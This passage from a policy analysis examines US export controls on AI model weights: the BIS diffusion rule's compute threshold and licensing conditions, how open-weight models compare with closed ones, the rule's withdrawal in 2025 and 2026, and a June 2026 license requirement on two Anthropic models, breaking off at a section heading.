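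Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives two other estimates from September. Epoch AI found an average gap of about four months on its own index of general ability. Mozilla based the other estimate on data from METR, a nonprofit that rates models by how long their tasks would take a person. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could, and that length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so they were about 4.4 months ahead. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where a lead matters most for national security. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open model on Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported this result in *The Epoch Brief* in October, before the K3.1 Pro weights came out.

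| Measure | Open-weight model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, December 3 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Artificial Analysis index, December 3 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 6 |
| Epoch AI's general index (Mozilla) | average | 4 |
| Length of tasks, METR data (Mozilla) | best open models | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI's cyber index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

These figures describe models that the public could use. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The control would also have covered the weights of unreleased models, whose lead over open models must be longer than the table suggests.

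An average also hides large differences between tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 39.4% without tools, against 65.8% for the closed competition. The gap was wider on ProgramBench, where models rebuild entire programs, with K3.1 Pro scoring 31.5% against 65.0%. The difference may not matter for a lot of everyday commercial work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks that had driven Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

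It is not clear that the gap is closing. In June 2026, Dborin fitted a line to the gap on one Artificial Analysis index that reached zero on December 3, 2026 (*Prediction*, 2026). Dborin did not take the result very seriously, because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On that date, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. Raschka's figures for the gap at release also show no steady decline: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3.

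Mozilla's data do point to convergence. The length of tasks that open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Dborin's example is a good reason not to rely on that calculation.

So the objection holds for any particular model but not, so far, for the frontier. The weights of a closed model lose most of their value to a thief within about half a year of its release, but each new model is worth stealing for about as long. Whether three to seven months justifies a worldwide license requirement depends on whether anyone uses the time. That is long enough to fix software flaws that a new model has found, for example, but not to stockpile vaccines.

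### What the open models of 2026 would have done to the threshold

Had the rule still been in force, the two versions of the floating threshold would have given very different results for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The version in BIS's explanation would exempt any closed model weaker than K3.1 Pro. On the index Raschka used, that includes every closed model released to the public before September 2026, including all those that Epoch AI's 2025 estimates put above 10^26 operations. The control would have covered only a handful of recent models and those that companies had not yet released.

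Even then, the choice of benchmarks would have decided some cases. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that K3.1 Pro had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index, so GPT-6 Astra would have been exempt by that measure. But in October GPT-6 Astra was tied for first on Epoch AI's index, above Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model that Raschka found level with K3.1 Pro. This suggests that GPT-6 Astra was still ahead of K3.1 Pro on Epoch AI's index. BIS might well have preferred to use that index, while an exporter would have preferred Artificial Analysis's.

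The threshold in Note 2 itself is based on operations and may not have moved at all. To reach 10^26 operations, Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens, ten times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it used, but even 40 trillion, which would be a lot, comes to only 2.5 × 10^25 operations. The additional training for K3.1 Pro would have to be several times larger than this to bring the total to 10^26. K3.1 Pro therefore probably took fewer operations than the original threshold, though nobody outside Moonshot can be sure.

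R could still exceed Moonshot's own total if other developers could not match its efficiency. Moonshot's technical report describes many of its methods, which Wallstreetcn credits with making training almost 2.5 times as efficient. But Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. A developer working only from published methods might therefore need considerably more operations than Moonshot did. It is unclear whether that would lift R above 10^26.

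If the threshold did not rise, xAI would have needed a license to export the weights of Grok-3, which was trained with well over 10^26 operations, even though anyone could download the far more capable K3.1 Pro. BIS wanted to avoid this situation when it argued that nobody would bother to divert a weaker closed model. The cause is the phrase about the most efficient published methods. As methods improve, developers can train better open models without using more operations, so open models can overtake the old closed ones while R stays below 10^26. BIS ruled out a decrease in R, but it needed R to increase. It could have fixed this by using the test in its own explanation, although the threshold would then have depended entirely on benchmarks.

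### The open-weight exclusion of August 2026

The Trump administration also appears to have left open-weight models out of its own policy for advanced AI. In August 2026 it completed a voluntary framework under which the government evaluates the cyber abilities of new models before public release. The White House did not publish the text, but Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, relying on Axios's reporting, says the framework covers only closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk. The definition of "state-of-the-art" is not public either.

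The White House did not explain the exclusion, but Tech Brew suggests two likely reasons. One is that a safety review achieves little when anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. This is not very convincing, because a review before release is the last chance to find a dangerous ability while the developer can still withhold the weights. The other is competition with China. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had said the administration was very interested in building up American open-source AI and wanted the rest of the world to adopt it over other models. Reviewing open weights could have discouraged American companies from publishing them.

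According to Mozilla, Washington had also debated a ban on open weights that summer and decided against it. The reasoning had changed since January 2025, when BIS could point out that the best open models were weaker than the closed ones and below its threshold. By August 2026, Chinese companies were publishing models only a few months behind the frontier, which seems to have given the administration a reason to want more American open models.

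## Who would have needed a license, and on what conditions

If 4E091 covered a company's model, the company needed a license to send the weights to any other country, including Canada and the United Kingdom. Section 742.6(a)(13) of the amended regulations imposed this requirement on exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS relaxed it through one license exception and an exemption for employees. Both depended mainly on where the company receiving or holding the weights had its headquarters.

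### How BIS would have judged an application

BIS controlled the weights mainly for "regional stability", the same reason it gave for the worldwide control on chips. It added an anti-terrorism control for Iran, Syria and North Korea. It also barred exporters from using Strategic Trade Authorization, a license exception that covers many other sensitive shipments to friendly countries. A company that did not qualify for the one remaining exception would have had to apply for a license.

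The Bureau of Industry and Security described its policy for these applications in three different ways. In one passage of its explanation, it said it would presume denial for every application, because a single diversion could do extreme damage. A page later, it said it would presume approval for the United States and eighteen listed allies and partners, and denial for all other destinations. The regulation itself, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), bases the presumption on headquarters. Under section 742.6(b)(14), the bureau would presume denial if the end user or its ultimate parent is headquartered outside the listed countries, with no presumption for other end users.

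| Who would receive the weights | Second version in the explanation | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Indian company, in India | denial | denial |
| Indian company's subsidiary, in France | approval | denial |
| American company's subsidiary, in India | denial | no presumption |

Law firms also summarized the policy differently. ArentFox Schiff told clients to expect approval for the listed countries and for companies with headquarters there. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* described a presumption of denial for applications generally. The regulation itself would have been binding. A test based on headquarters also fits BIS's worry about diversion better, since a subsidiary in Paris can instantly pass a file to its parent company. But the test left a gap, because an American company's office in Shanghai faced no presumption of denial under this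 paragraph of the regulation, although BIS would have been very unlikely to approve the export.

A license for weights would normally have lasted four years, compared with one year for the most advanced chips.

### The exception for companies from allied countries

The exception was called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, or AIA. The recipient, or its ultimate parent, had to have its headquarters in one of these places:

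- United States and Canada
- Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom
- Australia, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan

BIS chose places whose governments had taken steps to prevent the diversion of advanced technology and whose firms were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security and foreign policy interests. The list included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, leaving out Poland, Austria and Portugal, among others. It also left out Switzerland, Israel, Singapore and India.

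The recipient could be located anywhere outside Macau and Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. A Japanese company's branch in Brazil qualified, for example, but a Brazilian company's branch in Japan did not. The regulation required the recipient "or" its ultimate parent to have its headquarters in a listed country, which could be read to admit a French company with a Chinese owner. BIS ruled out that reading in its explanation, which excluded any company whose ultimate parent was based outside the listed countries.

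Exporters of weights would have had little paperwork. A company that received chips under the exception had to certify in writing how it would use them, and the exporter had to send BIS the certificate if the recipient was getting a very large amount of computing power. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) suggests that exporters of weights faced similar duties. But in eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, the government's online copy of the provision, both duties apply only to chips and the equipment that contains them. A company exporting weights had to keep records, but BIS might have learned of the export only by inspecting those records. This is surprisingly little oversight for an item that BIS thought nobody could get back after a theft, and it meant that much depended on how the recipient stored the weights.

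### The storage conditions

BIS set the storage conditions in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of supplement no. 10 to part 748. It had written those paragraphs for "validated end users", data center companies that it approves in advance to receive chips. Under AIA, a facility that held weights had to meet them even without that approval.

Paragraph 14 covers the security of the building and its computers. The facility had to follow the US government's standard catalog of security controls at the level federal agencies require for their most sensitive unclassified cloud data, plus nine further controls. An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance every year. The operator needed ways to detect tampering and a plan to stop anyone from seizing the chips. Server rooms could not have windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless the site had an intrusion detection system with a response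 time of 15 minutes.

Paragraph 15 required the operator to keep the weights on dedicated devices that no other organization used. The operator also had to review every interface through which someone could reach the weights, directly or indirectly, and limit how much data could leave through it. If an interface let out enough data for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict it to narrow, well-defined functions, such as answering questions, and secure it against extraction.

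That limit is lower than it sounds. A connection carrying about 180 kilobytes a second, much slower than ordinary home broadband, could move the 2.8 terabytes of Kimi K3 in six months. A chat service would reach the same rate by sending 400 bytes of text a second to each of 450 people at once. Almost any popular service would therefore have needed the narrow kind of interface, which is the only kind most developers of closed models offer their customers anyway.

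The third set of conditions, in paragraph 18, concerns staff. The operator had to vet everyone with access to the data center or its systems. It could not give unescorted access to people on US sanctions lists, or to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of Macau or an arms-embargoed country. People who had worked for companies based in those places needed additional vetting. The operator also had to run a program to detect threats from insiders.

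Companies had until January 15, 2026, to comply with these three paragraphs, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule. If BIS had enforced the rule on schedule, exporters could have used the exception from May 2025 for weights in data centers that did not yet meet the conditions. BIS presumably allowed the extra time because certifying a data center is slow, but the first weights exported would have had the least protection.

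### Employees who are not US citizens

Showing controlled weights to a foreign employee in the United States would have counted as a deemed export. AI companies employ many foreign nationals, so requiring a license for each one would have been a serious burden.

Under section 742.6(a)(13), the license requirement did not apply to deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in the United States or another listed country. The exemption also covered deemed reexports, in which a company abroad shows the weights to an employee from a third country. A lab in San Francisco could therefore let an engineer with Indian citizenship work on the weights without a license.

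The exemption had no nationality limit, so it covered Chinese citizens. This seems lenient compared with paragraph 18, which barred some former employees of Chinese state bodies from walking unescorted through a data center that held the weights. An Iranian citizen would probably still have needed a license, because the exemption lifted only the regional stability requirement, not the separate anti-terrorism control.

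The exemption did not cover people who were not employees, such as a visiting researcher or a customer's engineer, or the staff of a company based outside the listed countries. An Indian company with a lab in California would have needed a license to show controlled weights to an engineer from India there, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

### Weights made outside the United States

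BIS extended US export law to weights that a foreign developer trained in another country by adding a foreign direct product rule in section 734.9(l). Rules of this kind cover foreign-made goods because of the US technology or equipment behind them. For weights, the reasoning has three steps:

1. A factory in Taiwan makes an advanced AI chip using American technology or software. An older foreign direct product rule already placed many such chips under US jurisdiction, and BIS now applied it to chips sent anywhere in the world.
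2. A developer in another country uses those chips to train a closed model that meets the 4E091 criteria. BIS treated the chips and servers as a "major component" of the plant that produced the weights.
3. The weights are therefore subject to US export law wherever they go next.

The rule gave the United States jurisdiction but did not itself require a license. A developer with foreign-made weights then had to follow the same steps as one with American weights, including checking whether the AIA exception applied.

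BIS added a note to cover weights changed after the original training. It mentions fine-tuning and quantization (storing each weight with less precision to make the file smaller). BIS explained that further training on uncontrolled chips would not free the weights from US jurisdiction, so a developer could not train a model on Nvidia chips, fine-tune it briefly on uncontrolled ones, and treat the result as a new product.

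WilmerHale interprets the rule more broadly, as also covering foreign weights that someone fine-tunes or quantizes on controlled chips. A model trained entirely on uncontrolled chips would then come under US law once someone quantized it on controlled Nvidia chips. The wording of the note allows this interpretation, but BIS did not give such an example.

### The warning to cloud providers

A developer can also rent chips from a cloud company, which may never learn what happens to the finished weights. BIS addressed this in its guidance for exporters, which lists "red flags", signs that a transaction may lead to an illegal export. An exporter who sees one is supposed to inquire before going ahead.

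Red flag 28 concerned cloud companies that helped train a 4E091 model for a customer that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, outside the listed countries. BIS saw a substantial risk that such a customer would export the weights to a destination for which a license was required. It told the provider to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If the customer did, either the provider should apply for a license or it should tell the customer to apply.

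BIS described the warning inconsistently. In the guidance, it applies to any provider with such a customer, and the provider "will have aided and abetted" a violation if the customer exports without a license. In its explanation, BIS discussed only providers in the United States whose customer is the US subsidiary of a foreign company, and wrote that the provider "may" have aided a violation. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) follows the narrower version.

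A red flag was formally only advice, but few providers would have ignored one, given the risk of liability. WilmerHale points out that aiding a violation is a strict liability offense, so a provider can be liable without intending any wrongdoing. The firm expected that cloud companies would probably have to make stricter compliance commitments as a result.

### Four cases

**An American lab stores its weights in Japan.** Copying the weights to a Japanese server is an export, so the worldwide license requirement applies. But the lab can use the AIA exception instead of applying for a license, because it is headquartered in the United States and the server is outside Macau and the embargoed countries.

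It is less clear whether the Japanese facility has to meet the storage conditions. WilmerHale thought they applied only outside the listed countries. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* treats them as a condition for every export of weights under AIA. BIS's explanation supports both interpretations. BIS wrote in one place that security conditions were for destinations with "heightened risks of diversion" and in another that no exporter could use the exception for weights without them.

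The wording of section 740.27 supports Perkins Coie's reading. The general permission for recipients in listed countries covers chips and the software and technology that go with them, but not weights. Only paragraph (a)(3) permits exports of weights, and it includes the storage conditions. But BIS wrote that paragraph (a)(3) "also" authorizes these exports, which suggests that the general permission already covered some of them. A careful lab would have secured the Japanese site to the full standard or asked BIS first.

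**The same lab stores its weights in its own data center in India.** India is not on the list, but AIA depends on where the company obtaining the weights is headquartered, and that company is still the American lab. The lab needs no license as long as the data center meets the storage conditions, which both law firms agree apply in this case.

If the data center does not meet the requirements, the lab has to apply for a license. The regulation does not presume denial in that case, although BIS's explanation suggests it would deny an application for India. If the lab instead gives the weights to an Indian cloud company, it cannot use AIA, and BIS would presume denial however well the company guarded the weights. An American lab that wanted to serve Indian customers from servers in India would therefore have had a strong reason to own the data center or rent from a company based in a listed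 country.

**A lab headquartered in the United Arab Emirates trains a model there on American chips.** The Emirates are not on the list either. The weights are subject to US law under the foreign direct product rule, even if no American worked on the model and the weights have never been in the United States. The lab can keep the weights where they are and sell access over the internet without a license, because this does not export or transfer them. It needs a license to copy them to its own servers in London or to sell them to another company in Dubai. The lab cannot use AIA, even for London, because it is headquartered in the Emirates, and BIS would presume denial.

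The lab might not have been allowed to train the model at all. If it had received its chips as a validated end user, paragraph 7 of the same supplement would have barred it from training a 4E091 model in the Emirates without BIS's authorization. The control on weights would have mattered most for a lab whose chips came without such a condition. Even that lab could have published its weights, because the exemption for published models also applied to foreign developers.

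**An American cloud company rents training capacity in Virginia to the Emirati lab.** The rental does not require a license under 4E091. Sending the finished weights from the United States to the Emirates does, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. Under red flag 28, the cloud company should ask about the lab's plans before training begins. If the lab leaves the weights in Virginia, it has not exported them, but it would need licenses to let its foreign employees there open them, because the employee exemption does not cover a company based in the Emirates.

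Many cloud companies would have faced a stricter condition. Those that became validated end users, to build large data centers around the world, would have needed BIS's authorization to train a 4E091 model for such a customer anywhere. Paragraph 7 applied this condition to their parent companies and subsidiaries, so it would have covered the data center in Virginia. The cloud companies could still have rented the lab computing power to run finished models. They could also have fine-tuned an existing 4E091 model, using no more than a quarter of the operations used to train the original.

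A cloud company without that status would have faced fewer restrictions in the United States than in Japan. To receive chips in Japan under AIA, it would first have had to certify that it would not use them to train a 4E091 model for a customer from outside the listed countries without BIS's authorization.

### The objection to claiming foreign-made weights

The main objection to the rule arises in the third case, where a foreign developer would have needed US permission to move its own work between its own offices, even if its staff, data and building were all foreign and the only American contribution was the technology behind the chips. The requirement would have covered companies from allied countries too. A French developer that trained a model in France on Nvidia chips would have needed a US license, with a presumption of denial, to sell the weights to an Indian bank, even if the French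 government had no objection.

BIS answered that foreign-made weights are just as dangerous as US-made ones, because someone who obtains them can use the model to plan a cyberattack or a biological weapon. BIS also argued that training with more than 10^26 operations was impossible without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers were using chips made directly with US technology. It did not want that technology to contribute to models that might end up with hostile users. It added that weights under US jurisdiction did not always need a license.

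AIA would have covered a French company's transfer of weights to its own secure site in Germany. It would not have helped the Emirati lab or the French company with an Indian customer.

The argument about danger is stronger. A control that covered only weights made in the United States would have been easy to avoid by training elsewhere, and it would have put American data centers at a disadvantage without making the models any safer. But the argument better explains why the United States wanted authority over weights trained abroad than why other governments should accept that authority, since the seller of a general tool like a chip does not usually keep a say over everything customers make with it.

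BIS could have asked the eighteen allies and partners to adopt similar controls, so that the French developer would have applied to the French government for a license. That would have taken much longer, and any country that declined would have left a gap. By acting alone, BIS got worldwide coverage at once, but it added to the grievances of governments whose cooperation it would have needed to find violations. According to Morrison Foerster, industry and US partners and allies protested against the diffusion rule as a whole before Commerce abandoned it.

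## How the rule was withdrawn, 2025 to 2026

The dispute over the diffusion rule was mostly about chips. Commerce dropped the whole rule, including its control on model weights, for reasons that concerned chips and diplomacy.

### The announcement of May 2025

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, Commerce announced its rescission in a press release, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS promised a regulation to formalize the rescission and, later, a replacement rule. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that BIS gave no timeline for the replacement and did not describe its contents.

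BIS gave two main reasons. It said the new requirements would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies, and that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. The second tier covered countries that were neither on the list of allies and partners nor under a US arms embargo.

Neither reason was specific to model weights. BIS did not argue that 10^26 operations was the wrong threshold or that the weights of advanced models were safe to export. The new guidance it issued that day also dealt with chips, covering the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, the use of American chips to train and run Chinese models, and ways to keep chips from being diverted.

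The diffusion rule was an interim final rule, which an agency puts into force before considering public comments. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, comments were due by May 15, two days after BIS announced its decision.

### Who argued what

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, criticized the rule as soon as the Biden administration released it. It argued in a statement that the federal government had been wise not to dictate how companies design, market and sell mainstream computers and software. Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, wrote that the rule threatened innovation and economic growth worldwide. Trade groups for chip companies (the Semiconductor Industry Association) and makers of chip-making tools (SEMI) had already complained to President Biden in a letter (Virtualization Review, 2025). *Nvidia exec says the AI chipmaker ‘looks forward’ to Trump’s return*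 (Dangor, 2025) reports that technology companies that buy the chips and countries left off the list for unlimited purchases were also unhappy.

Critics argued on commercial grounds that foreign buyers who could not get enough American chips would turn to other suppliers. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* summarizes their fear that competitors would fill the gap and eventually match American industry. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks, noted that BIS's reasons for withdrawing the rule were in line with industry's criticisms.

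Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had defended the rule in January 2025 as a way to build a trusted technology ecosystem around the world while managing the security risks of AI. She said this required considering allies' wish to share in the benefits (Fox Business, *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*).

The AI developer Anthropic also supported the rule, although it would have had to comply with the control on weights. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to Commerce two weeks before the withdrawal, it called the rule essential to competing with China and stopping chip smuggling, and asked the Trump administration to keep and strengthen it. The company's own summary, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), mentions that the rule covered weights but is mainly about keeping an American lead in computing power.

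Some objections to the chip quotas could also have applied to the weight control, which sorted countries into favored and unfavored groups too. But the weight control took much less away from foreign customers than the quotas did, because those customers could still use the models over the internet and most American developers were not offering copies of their best weights anyway.

The control on AI model weights would have affected few models at first. In May 2025, Grok-3 was the only released model clearly above the threshold, by Epoch AI's estimates. But chip companies stood to lose sales in most of the world immediately. This difference probably explains why the weight control drew so little attention, even though the law firm Steptoe described it as the first ever of its kind. Its withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that anyone had examined it and found it unworkable.

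### The replacement that BIS did not issue

BIS at first left open the possibility of keeping part of the rule. It said in the government's spring 2025 agenda of planned regulations that it intended to rescind "portions" of the changes and issue a more streamlined framework for exporting American AI technology. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) quotes the entry, which does not specify the portions.

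On February 26, 2026, a draft rule reached the White House office that reviews regulations. It would have required US approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A document seen by Reuters gave some of the terms under consideration. Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances between governments. For 200,000 or more, the foreign country might have had to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees.

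Commerce said on March 5 that it would not return to the Biden framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". But people who knew the Trump administration's draft told Reuters that it seemed quite burdensome too (Freifeld, 2026). The draft departed from the Biden rule's approach of exempting close allies from most of the restrictions on chips.

Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13 without giving a reason. A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration about how to achieve AI dominance and address security concerns. The draft's reported terms all concerned chips, and there was no public sign that the administration meant to replace the control on weights.

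Meanwhile, in January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau, including Nvidia's H200. According to Baker McKenzie, the conditions include independent testing in the United States and safeguards against unauthorized remote access.

### A rule in the books that nobody enforced

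The license requirement for weights stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for 18 months after the announcement. BIS had said it would not enforce the requirement, but only a new regulation could remove it.

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The act requires an agency to send a new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress can then use a fast procedure to disapprove it.

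Commerce mainly argued that the press release only began the process of rescinding the diffusion rule, so it was not a final decision. It also argued that the order to its staff only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO accepted the first argument for the planned rescission, since Commerce had not yet taken the steps needed to rescind the rule. But it found that the order not to enforce the rule was already final. Commerce had not presented the order as a draft or asked for comments, and the order applied to every company the rule covered.

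The second argument was about whether the order affected the rights and obligations of people outside the agency. GAO compared the order with the Education Department's twelve-month grace period for student borrowers, which GAO had not treated as a rule that agencies must send to Congress. Those borrowers still owed their payments and interest still accrued, so only the timing of penalties changed. Commerce, by contrast, had suspended the licensing requirements altogether. It had also told GAO that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which GAO took as further evidence that the order was more than an internal matter.

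GAO concluded in a decision on May 12, 2026 that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect. It had checked the regulations that April and found that they still contained the license requirement for weights and red flag 28, the warning to cloud providers.

The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters of advanced chips and covered weights to keep checking their transactions against the rule. The government has five years to bring a case under ECRA, so an unlicensed export in March 2026 could in principle lead to a case as late as March 2031, under a different administration. Pillsbury also warned of complications under General Prohibition 10, which bars companies from dealing in items they know were exported illegally. A company could at least argue that it had relied on BIS's public promise.

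Baker McKenzie was less concerned, calling Commerce's failure to notify Congress a procedural irregularity that did not change the status quo for companies exporting under the older provisions. This was the better description in practice, since BIS did not reverse its policy after GAO's decision. Pillsbury had warned about what a later government might do, which neither GAO's decision nor the press release could settle.

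BIS's decision not to enforce the diffusion rule also caused confusion about older chip controls. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, even if the chips were going to a subsidiary elsewhere. For the most powerful chips, the diffusion rule had folded this requirement into a new worldwide one. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, some exporters asked whether the older one still applied. BIS answered on May 31, 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, that it did.

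No such earlier requirement covered weights. Once BIS stopped enforcing the requirement for 4E091, a developer could send a closed model's weights abroad without a license, unless an embargo or a restriction on the particular buyer or use applied. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a license to receive the chips, but generally not to receive a model trained on them. American developers had strong commercial reasons not to give such a company their weights, so the gap may have made little practical difference.

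### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rescinded the diffusion rule in another interim final rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026 (91 FR 74970). In the new rule's summary, BIS treats the rescission as the formal completion of what it had announced in May 2025. Morrison Foerster confirms that the new rule removed ECCN 4E091 and most of the diffusion rule's other provisions. BIS kept a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

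The new rule was mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power they could not import. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

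Since 2009, BIS had held that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy. BIS closed much of this gap by regulating the chips instead of the rental. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers. The requirement also covers customers from Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries. A customer counts as Chinese, for example, if it or its ultimate parent has its head office in China.

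"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The Nvidia A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 312 × 16, or 4,992, and the limit is about 2,400 A100s. At full rated speed, that many chips would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, so a customer below the limit would have great difficulty training a model of the size that 4E091 covered.

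BIS adds together the computing power of data centers that operate as a single network, so a company cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among them. The requirement also applies if a data center takes on such customers after receiving its chips. Data centers that were already serving them above the limit have 90 days from the effective date to get a license. BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online stores and social media companies use.

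BIS also added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The new requirement is much narrower than the diffusion rule's worldwide one, though it will be unwelcome in the five countries for similar reasons.

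The new controls limit a company's ability to train an advanced model but not the transfer of a finished one, which BIS had also set out to restrict in January 2025.

The limit on rented chips would do little to stop a company from running weights it had obtained. A model the size of Kimi K3, at 2.8 terabytes, would fit in the memory of 35 A100s with 80 gigabytes each. Practical use would take more chips, but a company could run dozens of copies on 2,400 chips, which is below the limit. It would need far more chips to serve a mass market, but not to carry out a cyberattack or a weapons project.

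BIS kept its power to require individual companies to get licenses after 4E091 was removed. It had used that power in June 2026 for two of Anthropic's models.

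## The June 2026 license requirement on two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all its customers within hours, and Lutnick withdrew the requirement eighteen days later. Commerce's regulations already included a control on model weights, but the department had chosen not to enforce it. Lutnick instead used a private letter to restrict the use of a closed model over the internet, which BIS had deliberately left unrestricted in the diffusion rule.

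### Eighteen days in June

In April, Anthropic had shared an earlier Mythos model with only a limited group of companies and institutions because it considered the model too good at finding software vulnerabilities to distribute more widely. By early June, about 200 firms had access through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only program, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

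On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the general public with filters that block many cybersecurity requests and pass them to an older model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Lutnick's letter arrived three days later, at 5:21 p.m. It required a license for exports, reexports and transfers of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The requirement expressly included deemed exports, so Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States lost access too. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance.

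American customers could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that this included the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy for losing access.

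Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on June 15. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

Lutnick relaxed the requirement on June 26 in a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes. The letter let a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For four days, selected organizations could use Mythos 5 while the public could not use Fable 5, which had more safeguards. This would make sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than the filters.

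In a third letter, dated June 30, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

### The government's concern and Anthropic's answer

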